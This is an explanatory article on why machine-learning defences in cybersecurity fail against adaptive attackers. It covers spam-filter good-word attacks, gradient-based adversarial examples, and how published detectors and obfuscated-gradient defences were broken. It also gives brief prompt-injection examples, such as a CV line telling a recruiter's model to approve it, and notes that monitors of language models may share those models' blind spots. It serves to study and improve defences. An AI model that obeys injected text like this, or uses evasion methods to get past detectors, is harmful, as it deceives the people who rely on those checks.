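# Why machine-learning defences fail against adaptive attackers in cybersecurity

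## Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of defences against those attacks. In cybersecurity most of these systems are classifiers, which assign an input to a class such as malicious or harmless. Email providers use classifiers to filter spam, antivirus products to recognise malware (software written to do harm), browsers to flag phishing pages that imitate a bank or an employer, and intrusion detectors to find signs of a break-in in network traffic. Spam filters were the first targets. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of the field from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the early demonstrations against them to 2004.

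A classifier runs under benign conditions when nobody chooses inputs to make it err, and under adversarial conditions when someone who gains from its errors chooses inputs to cause them. Developers have traditionally measured a classifier's accuracy under benign conditions, on a fixed set of examples, and then deployed it against spammers and malware authors. Some of these are adaptive attackers, who learn how a defence works and change their method to counter it.

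### Training and testing

Training begins with labelled examples, such as a large set of programs that analysts have marked malicious or harmless. Software converts each program into features, a list of numbers describing properties such as its size, the system functions it calls or how often certain byte sequences occur. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions differ more from the labels. A model can do well on its training examples by fitting their peculiarities, so developers hold back some labelled examples from training and measure the error on those.

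Using held-out examples to predict future accuracy depends on the training examples, the test examples and the inputs in use all coming independently from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of inputs in the same proportions. When this condition holds, the test is informative. If a detector gets 100 of 10,000 held-out samples wrong, its measured error is 1%, and random sampling typically shifts that figure by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

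Accuracy on ordinary data is an average. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) points out that a model with a low expected error may still perform arbitrarily badly on any given input. The average weights each input by how often it occurs, so inputs that almost never occur by chance hardly affect it, however badly the classifier handles them. An attacker can send those inputs deliberately and repeatedly.

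### Average error and error under attack

The error that an ordinary test estimates is

$$\text{average error} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its true class, and $P$ is the distribution of the pairs $(x,y)$. The classifier $f$ assigns $x$ the class $f(x)$. The term $\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\neq y\}$ equals 1 when that class is wrong and 0 when it is right, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over $P$. The whole expression, which authors often shorten to $\mathbb{E}[f(x)\neq y]$, is therefore the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

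Under attack, one further element enters:

$$\text{error under attack} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big]$$

The set $A(x)$ contains every version of $x$ that the attacker could submit, including $x$ unchanged, and $x'$ is any one of them. The maximum equals 1 if the classifier errs on any version, so the classifier counts as correct on $x$ only if it is right on all of them.

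The maximum is inside the average because, as *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) notes, the change can depend on the input, so the attacker may alter each program differently. The same paper observes that the error under attack can never be lower than the average error, and calls the difference boundary risk. The average error alone does not show how large this difference is. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 1,000 unaltered malicious programs, and 400 of the other 990 could each get past it with some permitted change. The average error on these programs is 1%, the error under attack is 41%, and the boundary risk is 40 percentage points.

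Papers define $A(x)$ differently. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses a definition common in image research, where the set contains every input within a fixed distance of $x$, so that, for example, no pixel changes by more than a set amount. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) allows any set of changes. The more general version suits security better, since a malware author has no reason to keep a change small. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) write in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that a malware author needs a program that keeps its malicious behaviour and evades detection.

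Both formulas compare the verdict with the original class $y$, which makes sense only if the change does not alter the true class. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) shows that definitions which agree under this condition can give different results when it fails. If an attacker deletes the harmful part of a program, the verdict "harmless" becomes correct, and the attacker has not evaded the detector. For a malware detector, $A(x)$ should therefore contain only programs that still run and still do harm. Checking this can take more work than producing the changed file.

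The two errors require different methods of measurement. Carlini and colleagues note that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate average performance, whereas the worst case is usually intractable to compute exactly. Testers approximate it by running attacks. A successful attack proves that a failure exists, but a better attack might succeed where others did not, so the measured error is a lower bound on the true error under attack. It can be far below the true error in a static test, which uses a fixed collection of attacks made without the defence in mind.

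Training for low error under attack is also harder in principle. *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* considers families of classifiers that are simple enough to learn from ordinary data (those with finite VC dimension). For some of these families and some sets of permitted changes, no learning procedure can guarantee robust performance if it must choose a classifier from within the family. This limit does not apply to procedures that may choose one from outside it.

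### Noise, drift and deliberate change

Random noise also alters inputs, but it rarely produces the worst case. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has about a 0.1% chance of seeing any failure and could easily conclude that the system never fails, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately and needs only one.

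Concept drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, whether or not an attacker intends it. Companies reword their invoices, software makers adopt new file formats, and a detector trained on last year's data makes more mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of twenty years of research, separates the study of such natural shifts, which assumes no explicit adversary, from the study of worst-case malicious changes. Drift replaces $P$ in the formulas with a different distribution, whereas an attack introduces the maximum over $A(x)$. Retraining on recent data is a natural response to drift, but an attacker can then choose a new change to the input. Attacks can also cause drift, because malware authors who rewrite their programs to get past detectors change the data that every detector will receive later.

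Attackers can intervene when a classifier is used or when it is trained. In an evasion attack, they alter an input so that the trained classifier $f$ gives the wrong verdict. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation. In a poisoning attack, they corrupt the data developers use to train or retrain the model, so that $f$ itself is wrong. A spammer attempts evasion by rewording a message to get it delivered, and poisoning by sending messages meant to end up in the filter's next training set. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to cybersecurity, where they targeted automatic worm-signature generation in 2006 and spam classification in 2008. The formula for error under attack holds $f$ fixed, so it covers only evasion.

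Prompt injection means placing text in data so that a language model treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it.

### Describing the attacker

To define $A(x)$, we must first decide who the attacker is. Security engineers do this in a threat model, which describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, abilities and budget. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the model's parameters. The threat model also defines what counts as breaking a defence. If developers claim resistance to changes up to a certain size, a larger change that succeeds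 does not refute the claim, although it may well show that the claim had little practical use.

With most detectors, an attacker wants to make a malicious program pass as harmless and has much less interest in making a harmless program look malicious. Testers can therefore attack only the malicious samples, provided they also report the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs that the detector wrongly flags. Without that rate, a useless detector that flagged every input would appear perfect because it would never miss an attack.

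An attacker's abilities concern what they can alter and what must stay intact when they do. Much research on images assumes that the attacker sets each pixel of the model's input directly. A malware author instead edits a file, and software then computes the features from it, often in ways that are hard for an outsider to reconstruct. The attacker's budget covers how many times they can query the model and how much computing power they have, the two limits that Tekeste and colleagues name. In practice, money and time also limit the attacker.

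Attackers differ in how much they know about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can calculate which changes to an input will move the output. An attacker with black-box access sees only outputs, sometimes a numerical score and sometimes just the verdict. Many realistic cases lie in between, for example when an attacker knows which features a product uses but not how the model weighs them. Even black-box access can be enough to evade a classifier. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods can do so with relatively few queries, typically fewer than 1,000.

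A transfer attack can need even less contact with the target. The attacker trains a substitute model, either on independently collected data or on the target's answers to queries. The attacker has full access to this substitute, so they build adversarial examples against it and then submit them to the target. Such examples often work on both models. One explanation, from research reviewed by Vassilev and colleagues, is that different models trained for the same task have partly overlapping boundaries between classes. They also cite researchers who demonstrated an evasion of Proofpoint's email protection system by training their own model and using what they learned from it against the real one.

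Transfer attacks are one reason to assume that the attacker knows the design. The assumption dates back to Kerckhoffs's principle, formulated by the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a system should stay secure even if everything about it is public except a small secret such as a key. According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret is legitimate only if its owner can easily replace it and nobody can extract it by querying the system. A trained classifier meets both conditions poorly. Replacing it means training another model, which may share the same weaknesses, and an attacker can use the classifier's answers to queries to build a substitute.

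According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025), white-box access became the most common test setting because it permits the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement of a defence. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access is a very strong assumption and regard black-box attacks as the most practical. A white-box result is best read as an estimate of the worst case, since it does not predict how often an outsider with a few hundred queries will succeed.

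### What repeated attempts do to a detection rate

Budget matters because an attacker who fails can usually try again. Take a detector that catches 99% of samples, and an attacker who can try 100 variants of one malicious program, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through. The probability that the detector catches all of them is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. At least one variant therefore gets through with probability

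$$1-(1-0.01)^{100}\approx 0.63$$

or 63% of the time. With 69 variants the attacker already has even odds, and with 299 the chance reaches 95%. A better detector, one that catches 99.9%, cuts the chance for 100 variants to about 10%, but an attacker who can afford 1,000 variants is back at 63%.

This calculation unrealistically assumes that each variant's chance of evading detection is independent of the others. The 99% is an average over many different samples, but the 100 variants all derive from one program and face one classifier. If the detector relies on a feature that every variant keeps, it will catch them all. Even if each variant has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does can be anywhere from 1%, if all the variants succeed or fail together, to 100%, if exactly one always succeeds.

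The defender can lower the attacker's chances further by reacting to failed attempts, which leave traces. For example, a provider can block an account that submits dozens of near-identical files. David C similarly argues that someone attacking a system built on a language model will probably have to refine the attack, so failed tool calls may reveal it early.

An attacker who sees a score after each attempt can keep the changes that lowered it and drop the rest, so later variants have a much better chance than 1% of evading detection. An attacker who owns a copy of the product, or a good substitute, can do all of this offline and send only the variant that works, so the defender sees no failed attempts.

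Stacking detectors helps less when they miss the same attacks. Two detectors that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss only 0.01% if their errors were independent, but still 1% if their errors overlapped completely. Vassilev and colleagues warn that detectors monitoring a language model may fail on the same inputs as the model itself.

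## Why a small change can reverse a classifier's verdict

An attacker who knows how a classifier weighs evidence does not need to guess repeatedly. Spam filters are a simple example. Many statistical filters of the early 2000s were naive Bayes filters, which give every word a weight. The weight is the logarithm of the ratio between the word's frequency in spam and its frequency in legitimate mail, so words more common in spam have positive weights and words more common in legitimate mail have negative ones. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

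Suppose a message contains four suspicious words with a weight of +0.6 each, meaning that each is about 1.8 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. The total is 2.4, and a filter with a threshold of 1.0 blocks the message. The spammer then adds five innocent words with a weight of −0.3 each:

$$4\times 0.6 + 5\times(-0.3) = 0.9$$

The message now passes, although the four suspicious words and the offer are unchanged. The word "naive" refers to the assumption that words occur independently of one another within each class. Under that assumption, each added word counts as separate evidence that the message is legitimate, even if the word is unrelated to the rest of the message.

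### Innocent words in spam

Spammers had little success with this at first. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) saw only two ways past such a filter: adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. He reported that his own filter still caught over 99.7% of spam. He had argued in 2002 that the most useful innocent words, such as the names of a recipient's friends, differ from person to person, so spammers could not know them.

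Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks on the POPFile spam filter that he had presented at MIT in 2004. One added random words to spam, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. The other put a web bug in each message, a remote image that lets the sender detect when the message is opened. Graham-Cumming used this feedback to train a second filter on the words that had succeeded. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get spam through. He considers this attack impractical, and a mail program that does not load remote images removes the feedback.

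In the same year, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between two players. The spammer gains utility from each delivered message and loses some with each change. They look for the set of changes that brings the score below the threshold with the smallest loss, and leave the message alone if that loss would exceed the gain from delivery. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages when they were unaltered, all 481 when the spammer could add up to 20 words, and 408 when the spammer could instead replace up to 20 words with synonyms.

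They then built a filter that anticipates the attack. For each incoming message $x'$, it adds up the probabilities of all the spam that a spammer with the best strategy would have turned into $x'$:

$$P_{\text{attack}}(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,T(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam})$$

Here $T(x)$ is the spammer's best alteration of $x$, or $x$ itself if no alteration would benefit the spammer. This filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no legitimate ones when the spammer added words, and it missed 164 spam messages when the spammer substituted synonyms. The test favoured the defence, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy while the spammer was still planning against the old filter.

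Real spammers know much less than the one in this game. *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how much they need to know. Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail users to train a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them to separate the two classes as well as possible. They set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a high rate that partly reflects users' labelling errors. They then estimated how many added words would get half of the blocked spam through.

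| What the attacker does | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public text, without queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Queries the filter for words that work | 59 words (3,083 queries) | 20 words (4,262 queries) |
| Queries the filter for the words that work best | 29 words (61,982 queries) | 9 words (68,987 queries) |

An attacker with no access to the filter can still pick words that are common in public text, such as news articles, and rare in public archives of spam. The figures of 112 and 149 come from the collection of text that worked best against each filter, and an attacker would not know in advance which collection that was. With the least effective collection, the numbers rose to 257 and 735. Random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because so many spammers were already adding them.

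The maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but nine well-chosen words were enough to defeat it because training had given a few words very large negative weights. A single word could provide 63% of the reduction in spam score that a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Finding the best words took almost 69,000 queries, but Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for someone who wants to deliver 10 million messages.

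Frequent retraining was the only remedy they found effective. The query attacks cut the amount of blocked spam by between 63% and more than 99%, but after retraining on altered messages, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the old word list. When Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which both sides responded, the two never reached a stable state. The words that the spammer added became common in spam and lost their negative weights, so the spammer dropped them. They then became rare in spam and regained their negative weights, which made them useful to the spammer again.

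Poisoning a filter took far more effort than altering a message. Graham-Cumming attacked a filter that retrained itself on its own verdicts. He sent it messages that each contained one made-up word, to dilute the weights of real spam words. He needed 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages past the filter.

### Many tiny changes at once

An image classifier also combines evidence, but from far more inputs. Using handwritten digits and malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can find the most damaging changes by following the gradient, which measures how steeply the classifier's score rises or falls with each input. A neural network passes its inputs through successive layers of weighted sums. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change that would make such a network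 misclassify a given image. They found such a change for every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained with a linear score how changes too small to see can have a large effect. Let the score be $\sum_i w_i x_i$, where $x_i$ is an input and $w_i$ its weight, and suppose the attacker may move each input by at most $\epsilon$. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker increases every input that has a positive weight and decreases every input that has a negative one. Each contribution then has the same sign, and the score rises by

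$$\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|=\epsilon\,m\,n$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of inputs.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, because each pixel has three colour values. Suppose the average weight has a size of 0.01 and the attacker moves each value by 1/255 of its range, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can record. The shift is

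$$\frac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 5.9$$

Each input contributes only about 0.00004 to the total shift of 5.9. That shift reverses the verdict only if the original score was close enough to the threshold.

Random changes of the same size have almost no effect. If each input moves up or down by 1/255 at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For weights of equal size it is

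$$\frac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times\sqrt{150{,}528}\approx 0.015$$

The deliberate change is 388 times as effective as random noise of the same size. Random noise would typically have to move each value by 388 steps to shift the score by 5.9, but the whole range from black to full brightness is only 255 steps.

This is why a classifier's accuracy under random noise is a poor guide to its accuracy under attack. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that people could hardly read the images, and a classifier still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to 0%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that training on noisy images made little difference. Their network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits without noise training, and 86.2% and 90.4% after training with two kinds of random noise. Adversarial training, in which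 the training algorithm attacks the current model and adds the resulting examples to the training data, reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

A deep network as a whole is not linear, but near any given image its gradient supplies approximate weights. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and moves every input by the same amount in the direction that raises the loss:

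$$\eta=\epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the perturbation, $J$ the loss and $\theta$ the model's parameters. This method produced the 89.4% failure rate by moving each pixel by a quarter of its range. A change that large is easy to see, but people can still read the digits. The network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

### Competing explanations

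The arithmetic shows how small changes can add up, but not why training produces models with such exploitable weights or why an attack on one model often works on another. Researchers have proposed several answers.

Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity. Engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, but the same property lets small changes add up. As this explanation predicts, a linear classifier that distinguished threes from sevens with an error of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong under attack. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation on deep networks, many of which consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together. If linearity were the whole explanation, the path from an image to its adversarial version should stay within one piece. It crossed many, and more than paths in random directions did.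 This refutes the strict version of the explanation, but not a weaker one in which the slopes of successive pieces are similar enough for their effects to add up. The success of an attack that computes the gradient only once supports the weaker version.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019) looked for the cause in the data. Images contain patterns that predict the class but that people do not use, such as faint textures, and training for accuracy does not stop a model from using them. To test this, they altered each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to another class, chosen at random. They then relabelled the image with that class, so a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on the relabelled images alone and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled ones, where it did far better than guessing. The visible content of the training images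 could not have helped, since the labels had no relation to it, so the slight alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of cats. Innocent words play a similar role in a spam filter, because they predict legitimate mail and a spammer can add them at will.

The relabelling experiment shows that useful but fragile patterns can produce adversarial examples, but it doesn't rule out other causes. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found another cause inside the model. Networks often represent more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions representing these concepts cannot all be at right angles, so evidence for one concept alters the readings for others. For example, if three directions are spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, one unit of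 evidence for one concept lowers the readings for the other two by half a unit each. Ordinary inputs activate few concepts at once, which keeps the interference small, but an attacker can activate combinations that never occur naturally.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task in which the true class is the one with the most evidence in the input, so they could recompute the true class after any change to the input. When a network had fewer dimensions than classes, the attacks they found closely matched the predicted directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 is a perfect match, and random directions score about 0). When it had as many dimensions as classes, they found no adversarial example in 1,000 attempts. The task was the same in both cases, so the vulnerability in this setting came from compressing the classes into fewer dimensions.

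Superposition may also explain transfer attacks. In the digit experiments by Szegedy and colleagues, between 2% and 87% of adversarial examples also fooled a second model, depending on the pair of models. In the artificial task, transferred attacks succeeded 98% of the time when correlations in the data forced different networks into the same arrangement of concepts, and 5% of the time when the data had no correlations.

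The evidence from photographs is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and compared the attacks they found with the pattern expected from interference. The correlation was 0.89 when they compressed the network's final representation into two dimensions, but accuracy on unaltered images was only 59%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, and accept that other causes may matter more elsewhere.

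Other researchers have derived adversarial examples from the geometry of high-dimensional space. Suppose each input consists of 150,528 independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, and a classifier errs on 1% of inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 2.33 of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A typical input has a length of about 388, so a change of 0.6% of that length is enough to turn at least half of all inputs into errors.

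In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proved a similar result for points on a high-dimensional sphere, and Shafahi and colleagues (2018) found more general conditions under which no classifier can avoid adversarial examples. Both results apply only to data spread widely through the input space. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images, and people recognise them despite small changes. High dimension alone therefore does not rule out a robust image classifier.

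Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shifted attention from the data to the set of inputs that a network accepts. For each class, they studied all the images that a network assigns to it with a confidence above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and adjusting the image until the network reached that confidence. They then measured how many dimensions the samples fill, using the participation ratio

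$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio equals 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of inputs if the variation is the same in every direction.

The images that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently accepted as members of one class filled about 3,060 of the 3,072 input dimensions, while real photographs of one class filled about 10. For larger images with 150,528 dimensions, the figures were over 130,000 for the network and about 20 for photographs. Most of the accepted samples looked like noise to people.

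A set that fills almost every dimension is close to almost every point. Using a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues calculated that each dimension missing from the accepted set adds 1/6 to the expected squared distance from a random image. With 3,072 inputs, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a set with few dimensions to about 50 for one that fills them all. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had accepted sets with fewer dimensions, and random images lay further from those sets. Even the most robust networks had accepted sets with about 250 dimensions, and samples from these sets resembled real objects only for the classes with the fewest dimensions.

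This account avoids the earlier objection because it depends on which images the network accepts, not on how widely real images spread. The evidence is still a correlation, since nobody had trained the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of their accepted sets. The measurements of dimension and distance are also not independent. Each sample starts as random noise, so if the accepted set is nearby, the search ends early and the sample keeps most of the noise's dimensions.

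Too little training data may also make classifiers vulnerable. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) analysed two classes with normally distributed inputs and showed that a single example can be enough for high ordinary accuracy. For high accuracy under attack, any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of input features. The proof covers only one family of distributions, so it does not show that more data would be enough on real tasks.

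### Robustness and accuracy

Making a classifier robust may reduce its accuracy on ordinary data if part of that accuracy comes from patterns that an attacker can reverse. Tsipras and colleagues (2018) proved that this happens in a type of artificial task. In one example, a single feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true class 95% of the time. Another 10,000 features are almost useless individually, with a mean of +0.03 for one class, −0.03 for the other and a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class 99.9% of the time.

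An attacker who can move every feature by 0.06 turns a mean of +0.03 into −0.03, and this classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Robustness therefore lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs by about five percentage points.

The trade-off arises because the permitted change is large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that in standard image collections, images of different classes lie further apart than the usual attacks can move them. They concluded that a classifier could in principle be both accurate and robust, and attributed the observed losses to current training methods. In an early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training even reduced a handwritten-digit classifier's ordinary error from 0.94%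 to 0.84%.

The trade-off is more plausible for spam, where the permitted changes are much larger. When Lowd and Meek restricted the size of the weights in their maximum entropy filter, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes, and they expected tighter limits to reduce its accuracy on ordinary mail. Added words could not lower the score of a filter with no negative weights, but such a filter would lose the evidence that clears a legitimate message containing a few suspicious words.

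### Whether the change has to be small

Image researchers often limit the size of a change, which is convenient because a picture that looks the same to everyone still belongs to the same class. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) objects that real attackers seldom need to keep their changes small. It asks researchers who study a set of attack rules for security reasons to give at least one convincing example of a situation where those rules would apply.

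Changes to spam need not be small, because the recipient never sees an original to compare it with. The 112 words that defeated the naive Bayes filter could easily double the length of a short advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues instead set the limit at the point where the changes cost more than a delivery is worth or the message no longer helps to sell the product. Similarly, someone who uploads a pirated film past a copyright filter can make noticeable changes as long as viewers tolerate them.

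The objection weakens claims of robustness more than it weakens evidence of successful attacks. A classifier that fails when the attacker is limited to tiny changes also fails when the attacker may do more, because the tiny changes are still available. But a classifier that withstands tiny changes may still fail against other kinds. One of the most robust networks that Salvatore and colleagues examined was still 71% accurate when each colour value could move by up to 8/255. That result does not show that the network would withstand an attacker who rotates the picture, covers part of it or starts from a different one.

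## Published defences that failed against adaptive attackers

Many defences against adversarial examples did well in their designers' tests and then failed when someone built an attack for them. Often the tests were at fault, because a static test measures less than the error under attack. It replaces $A(x)$, the set of everything the attacker could submit, with a short list of attacks $a_1,\dots,a_k$ and estimates

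$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{j\le k}\mathbf{1}\{f(a_j(x))\neq y\}\Big]$$

Here $a_j(x)$ is the version of $x$ that attack $j$ produces. The result is only a lower bound on the error under attack, and it is especially loose when the designers know the list, because they can adjust a defence until every listed attack fails. Those adjustments may do little against the other inputs in $A(x)$.

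*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built with knowledge of how the defence works, after its designers have fully specified it. If the designers then change the defence, the attacker may start again.

Athalye and colleagues also recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. Suppose a classifier is right on every unaltered image, and three attacks each fool it on a different 20% of them. Its accuracy is 80% against any one attack, but only 40% against an attacker who can try all three.

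### Detectors of adversarial examples

By 2017 many attempts to classify adversarial examples correctly had failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors from seven papers, using handwritten digits and the small photographs of CIFAR-10. They tested each detector against an attacker who did not know it existed and against one who knew everything about it, including its parameters. When the first attacker failed and the second succeeded, they also tested an attacker who knew the detector's design but had to train a substitute detector.

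Grosse and colleagues added an eleventh class to a network that classified the ten digits, and trained it to put adversarial examples there. This detector caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. Carlini and Wagner then ran the same attack algorithm directly on the eleven-class network, and it succeeded every time. The average distance between the altered images and the originals was 2.26, only 10% more than the 2.05 for the unprotected network. On CIFAR-10, the detector had to flag 40% of harmless images to catch 70% of attacks, even when the attacker was unaware of it.

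Gong and colleagues had instead trained a separate network as the detector, so the attacker needed an image that fooled two networks at once. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single classifier $G$ with one extra class:

$$G(x)_i=\begin{cases}Z_F(x)_i & i\le N\\[2pt] \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i=N+1\end{cases}$$

Here $Z_F(x)_i$ is the original classifier's score for class $i$ out of $N$, and $Z_D(x)$ is the detector's score, which is positive when the detector flags the image. A positive detector score gives the extra class a higher score than every real class (as long as the highest real score is positive), and a negative one leaves a real class with the highest score. An attack that makes $G$ choose a particular wrong digit therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The usual algorithm succeeded every time it was run on $G$.

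The exact formula an attack optimises matters because attack algorithms work poorly when its value varies over several orders of magnitude. Carlini and Wagner found that the most obvious formula often made a detector look much stronger than it was. A designer who tries only that formula can sincerely report that an adaptive attack failed.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detectors. Against an attacker with full knowledge of them, five gave no extra robustness, three gave slightly more, and two helped only on simple images. Carlini and Wagner concluded that the traits these detectors looked for were not intrinsic to adversarial examples, so an attacker could produce examples without them.

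### Hidden gradients

The strongest attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence can appear robust because it makes the gradient unusable. The adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker can reach them by finding another way to search. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients obfuscated. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed white-box robustness for all nine without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients.

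For example, the thermometer encoding defence replaces each colour value between 0 and 1 with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and a tiny change to 0.66 usually leaves the row unchanged. The output is therefore constant except at sudden jumps, so an ordinary gradient attack cannot use it to find which way to change the input.

Athalye and colleagues used a method they call Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which computes the network's output with the real encoding but calculates the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth ramp. Each step of the attack is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many steps. When each colour value could change by up to 0.031 (about 8/255), the attack reduced the network's accuracy to 0%, compared with 50% under the attack used by the defence's designers.

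Other defences hid the gradient behind randomness. Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random before classifying it, so a gradient computed for one random draw was a poor guide to the next. Their strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random draws, using the identity

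$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[f(t(x))\big]=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big]$$

where $t$ is a random transformation from the set $T$ and $f$ is here the classifier's numerical output. The left side is the direction that works best on average across all transformations, and the right side shows that a sample of draws is enough to estimate it. Accuracy fell to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the classifier erred ten times out of ten.

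A third group of defences passed the image through a long chain of computations, which made the gradient extremely small or extremely large. PixelDefend, for example, used a generative model to clean each image before classification, and had a claimed accuracy of 46% under attack. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 9% by computing the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

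The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They could not reduce the claimed robustness of two other defences, which both used adversarial training.

Adding a defence that hides gradients to adversarial training could make a network less robust. A network with both thermometer encoding and adversarial training had 80% accuracy in its designers' tests but 30% under the new attack, while a network with adversarial training alone kept 47%. The combined network had trained against an attack that the encoding had weakened.

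The original paper on thermometer encoding already contained a warning. A transfer attack had reduced the combined network to 67% accuracy, while the supposedly stronger white-box attack had left it at 80%. An attacker with white-box access can always run the transfer attack as well, so the white-box attack must have been malfunctioning. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of the same problem:

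- a single-step attack beats one that takes many steps;
- random search finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a larger permitted change brings no more successes;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

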